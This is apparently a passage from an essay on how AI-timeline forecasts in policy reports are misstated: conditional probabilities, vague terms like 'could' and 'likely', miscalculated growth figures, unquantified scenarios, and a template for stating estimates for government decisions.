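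A reader who learns about the missing condition can also overcorrect by multiplying the 40% by the 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The 40% already includes that chance, so the resulting 32% counts it twice.

An estimate's conditions are harder to restore when the text doesn't say whose estimate it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers nominated by over 30 countries, describes a pilot study on whether AI might speed up AI research enough to compress six years of progress, from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20% and superforecasters gave it 8%. The next sentence reports that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This figure is probably the superforecasters', since 18% is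 an increase from 8% but not from 20%. A hurried reader could conclude that experts became less confident when AI got better at research. The passage also gives no deadline beyond "the next few years".

If the 18% does belong to the superforecasters, their unconditional 8% implies that they gave AI at most a 44% chance (8/18) of becoming that good at month-long projects.

It also matters which way round a conditional probability goes. Suppose the superforecasters gave the condition a 40% chance. The probability of faster progress, given AI that is so good at research, is 18%. The probability of such AI, given faster progress, is

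(0.18 × 0.40) / 0.08 = 90%.

Writing "if progress speeds up that much, there is an 18% chance that AI outperforms human researchers" would swap the condition and the outcome and make the probability five times too small.

### When "could" becomes "will"

In another heading, the institute writes that experts "predict" AI will manage eight-hour tasks, with 80% success, by 2030. According to the text below it, the median expert gave this a 50% chance. Someone who read only the heading might reasonably take "predict" to mean a probability of 80% or 90%.

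RAND's report on AGI forecasting also treats two different statements by Dario Amodei as the same forecast. Sarma and colleagues quote his 2024 statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", then write that he "reaffirmed this timeline" in January 2026 by predicting AI at the level of Nobel laureates within one to two years. But 2026 was the earliest date he considered realistic, while one to two years from January 2026 means 2027 or early 2028. Either his prediction moved later or he was talking about two different points on his timeline.

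The word "plausibly" is too vague to show that forecasts agree. Sarma and colleagues cite "an independent European policy assessment" as evidence that different forecasting methods converge. The assessment concluded that AGI "could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier", which someone could accept whether they give AGI a 10% or a 90% chance by 2040. The assessment also adds little independent support, because it reviewed the same evidence and RAND itself published it.

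Sarma and colleagues use "could" well elsewhere. They write that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend in METR's time horizons holds, and by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persists. Each date has a stated condition, so readers can check which trend has held.

### Mixed events and old numbers

Forecasts of different events often end up in one list because the events have similar names. Sarma and colleagues report that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put "median AGI arrival around 2050", but her model was about the computing power needed to train *transformative* AI, which their second chapter treats as a different target from AGI. Their summary defines high-level machine intelligence much as the AI Impacts survey did, but their methods chapter applies Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition to the same survey.

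Reports can confuse different statistics in the same way that they confuse different events. In a footnote, the RAND team describes Daniel Kokotajlo as having moved "from ~2027 to ~2030", but 2027 was a mode and 2030 a median. The footnote's source is an article in which Kokotajlo and his colleagues complained about newspapers making this comparison.

Old data can look new if a writer gives only the year of publication. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the AI Impacts survey with a median of 2047 "the most recent" large-scale expert survey. The journal article came out in October 2025, but researchers had answered the survey in October 2023, before any of the reasoning models and agents that influenced later forecasts. It was the latest published survey in its series, and Sarma and colleagues left out only the date of the answers.

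RAND is unusually open about how it produced this report. Large language models wrote most of the prose from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers checked and revised it. They list recurring errors in the drafts, including outdated information, conflated concepts and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. Some of the remaining errors are of these kinds, though people also make them without AI.

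The clearest errors in the safety report concern numbers of years. Bengio and colleagues write in a summary box that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. Shortly afterwards, they calculate that it would grow about 3,000-fold by then if it kept increasing fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows 125-fold in three years (5³) and 3,125-fold in five (5⁵). The report appeared in February 2026, so "by 2030" should mean about four years if it refers to the start of 2030 and about five if it refers to the end. A 125-fold increase matches neither reading, though the vague deadline may explain part of the gap.

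Their figure for better algorithms has a similar problem. They write that, at the upper end of current estimates, AI could reach the same capabilities by 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computation. But the upper estimate is a sixfold improvement each year, which would cut computation 36-fold in two years and almost 1,300-fold in four. A 10- to 100-fold reduction over four years implies a yearly improvement of about two- to threefold, near the bottom and middle of the range.

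Some correct figures also went out of date very quickly. The safety report relied on the older finding that time horizons double every seven months. It projected that the horizon at 80% success would grow from half an hour to several hours by 2027. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, three months after the report came out. A policy document may take a year to write and stay in use for several more, so readers need to see when each estimate was made.

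### Scenarios without probabilities

Official documents about 2030 often avoid these errors by giving no probability for the future they describe. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios in February 2026 in Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues' *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026). The safety report presents them as follows:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
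|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its errors | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
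| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, like a human remote worker | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call these four scenarios "all plausible by 2030" and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. That is honest but very hard to get wrong, since progress has to stall, slow, continue or accelerate. They could have written the same text whether they gave acceleration a 3% chance or a 50% chance. Without numbers, readers may also drift toward 25% for each scenario, simply because there are four.

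The British government has taken the same approach. Its Government Office for Science released five scenarios in July 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to a takeoff with large economic effects. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups them by whether advances in AI will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. An earlier version, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, states that its scenarios "are not predictions".

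Scenarios can be useful without probabilities, because a department can ask how its plans would hold up in each one. They can also be checked against later results. In the OECD's first scenario, AI's gains run into fundamental limits after 2025, which looks much less likely than it did in February, given the 2026 results in mathematics and programming. But the four scenarios don't cover whether AI will transform society before 2030, since even the last one describes what AI can do and leaves open how widely people use it.

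### What does "likely" mean?

Writers can avoid numbers by using words such as "likely", but readers disagree about what those words mean. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant about a 65% chance. His colleagues had all approved the wording, but when he asked them what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

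Partly because of such cases, some institutions now attach a range of probabilities to each term. The table compares the scales used by American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

| Term | IPCC | American intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
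| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The scales use different terms for the same probability. A 15% chance of transformative AI before 2030 is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "very unlikely" on the US intelligence community's. A 60% chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale and "likely" on the US one. British intelligence agencies use "realistic possibility" for 40% to 50%, which is much higher than most people would guess. None of these scales includes "plausible" or "could".

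Readers can misread probability terms even when a report defines them. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than intended. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%, even with the official scale in front of them. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries. A report on AI timelines should therefore put the number next to the word every time, or use the number alone.

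### A template for stating an estimate

An estimate needs seven pieces of information. The table fills them in for the LEAP heading about 2050.

| Item | What to state | For the LEAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, and who decides whether it has | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists, as defined in the main text of the survey results |
| Deadline | The last day that counts | 2050 (the institute's summary gives only the year) |
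| Condition | Everything the estimate takes for granted | None, after removing the condition that the panel agrees before 2100 |
| Probability | A number or a range | About 40% |
| Source | Who gave it, and any calculation since | Median answers of LEAP's AI experts, multiplied together |
| Date | When the forecasters answered | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Spread | How much the forecasters disagree | Not in the summary, which gives medians |

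In its heading, the institute reported that most experts expect AGI before 2100 and gave 2050 as the median date. A better version would be:

*In spring 2026, the median answers of LEAP's AI experts implied about a 40% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists.*

The definition of AGI can follow in a second sentence. If there is only room for a short heading, "Experts see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050" omits some detail but states the probability correctly.

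Writers leave out the spread among experts more often than any other item, perhaps because it is easy to confuse with the timeline itself. The LEAP experts' range of dates for AGI, from 2039 to 2065, shows how uncertain a typical expert is about the year, not how much the experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues quote figures that do show disagreement, for another LEAP question about whether AI will solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040. The median expert gave it 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%.

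Reports of a change in opinion need the same care. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. The average did rise, but of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

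"Source" should include how the question was asked, if that could have affected the answer. Bouchard cites an extreme case from a 2023 survey by the same institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

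### Are such probabilities good enough for policy?

Some critics think governments should not use these numbers, however carefully they are stated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2024 about the probability that AI causes human extinction. They argued that forecasters cannot base this probability on how often similar events have happened, because there are none, or on a well-tested theory, because nobody has one. Forecasters can still use their judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor considered the resulting number only a feeling expressed with false precision. They argued that a government owes people a better justification for restricting what they may do.

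Much of this applies to timelines, because transformative AI has never arrived before and models of its arrival depend on inputs that nobody can measure well. In their table of how robust different signals are, Sarma and colleagues similarly rate predictions of specific dates "low", though they rate growth in computing power and the general shift toward earlier dates "high".

But the argument is weaker for timelines than for extinction. Forecasters can be scored on intermediate developments, such as benchmark results, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, and anyone who gave a probability for 2030 will be scored on it in three years. The scores so far do not show who is right about transformative AI, but they give reason to trust some forecasts less.

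Governments also have to act on some estimate, since a ministry that makes no preparations acts as if early arrival were too unlikely to matter. Whether an unreliable probability is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a program costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion in damage if transformative AI arrived before 2030, but would be useless otherwise. It is worth funding if the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. If one adviser says 8% and another says 30%, the ministry should fund it either way. If the program cost $4 billion, it would be worth funding only above 20%, and the ministry would have to decide which adviser to believe.

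This reasoning can be abused when the possible damage is enormous. If the same $1 billion might prevent $100 trillion in damage, any probability above 0.001% would justify spending it, and nobody can tell 0.001% from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust such arguments. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of precaution, while the harms of bad regulation, such as research that nobody starts, are hard to see.

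RAND advises treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Some measures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only if it comes soon, and a government should write down which developments would make it reconsider them. RAND suggests two, AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research.

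This is sensible advice for measures that are cheap or useful whatever happens, but governments still need probabilities. They can prepare seriously for only a few scenarios, and must choose them partly by likelihood. US planners may not agree on the exact chance of a war over Taiwan, but they spend much more preparing for one than for an invasion by Canada.

Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon could attract investment that brings the date forward, or frighten governments into passing rules that push it back. A policy document should therefore state whether its estimate assumes that government policy stays the same or allows for how governments may react to the forecast.

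The most useful estimates for a minister are often pairs of conditional ones. If a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, the minister learns little about what she can change. If he also gives it a 22% chance under present rules and a 12% chance if large training runs require a license, she can see how much difference he expects the license to make and ask him why.
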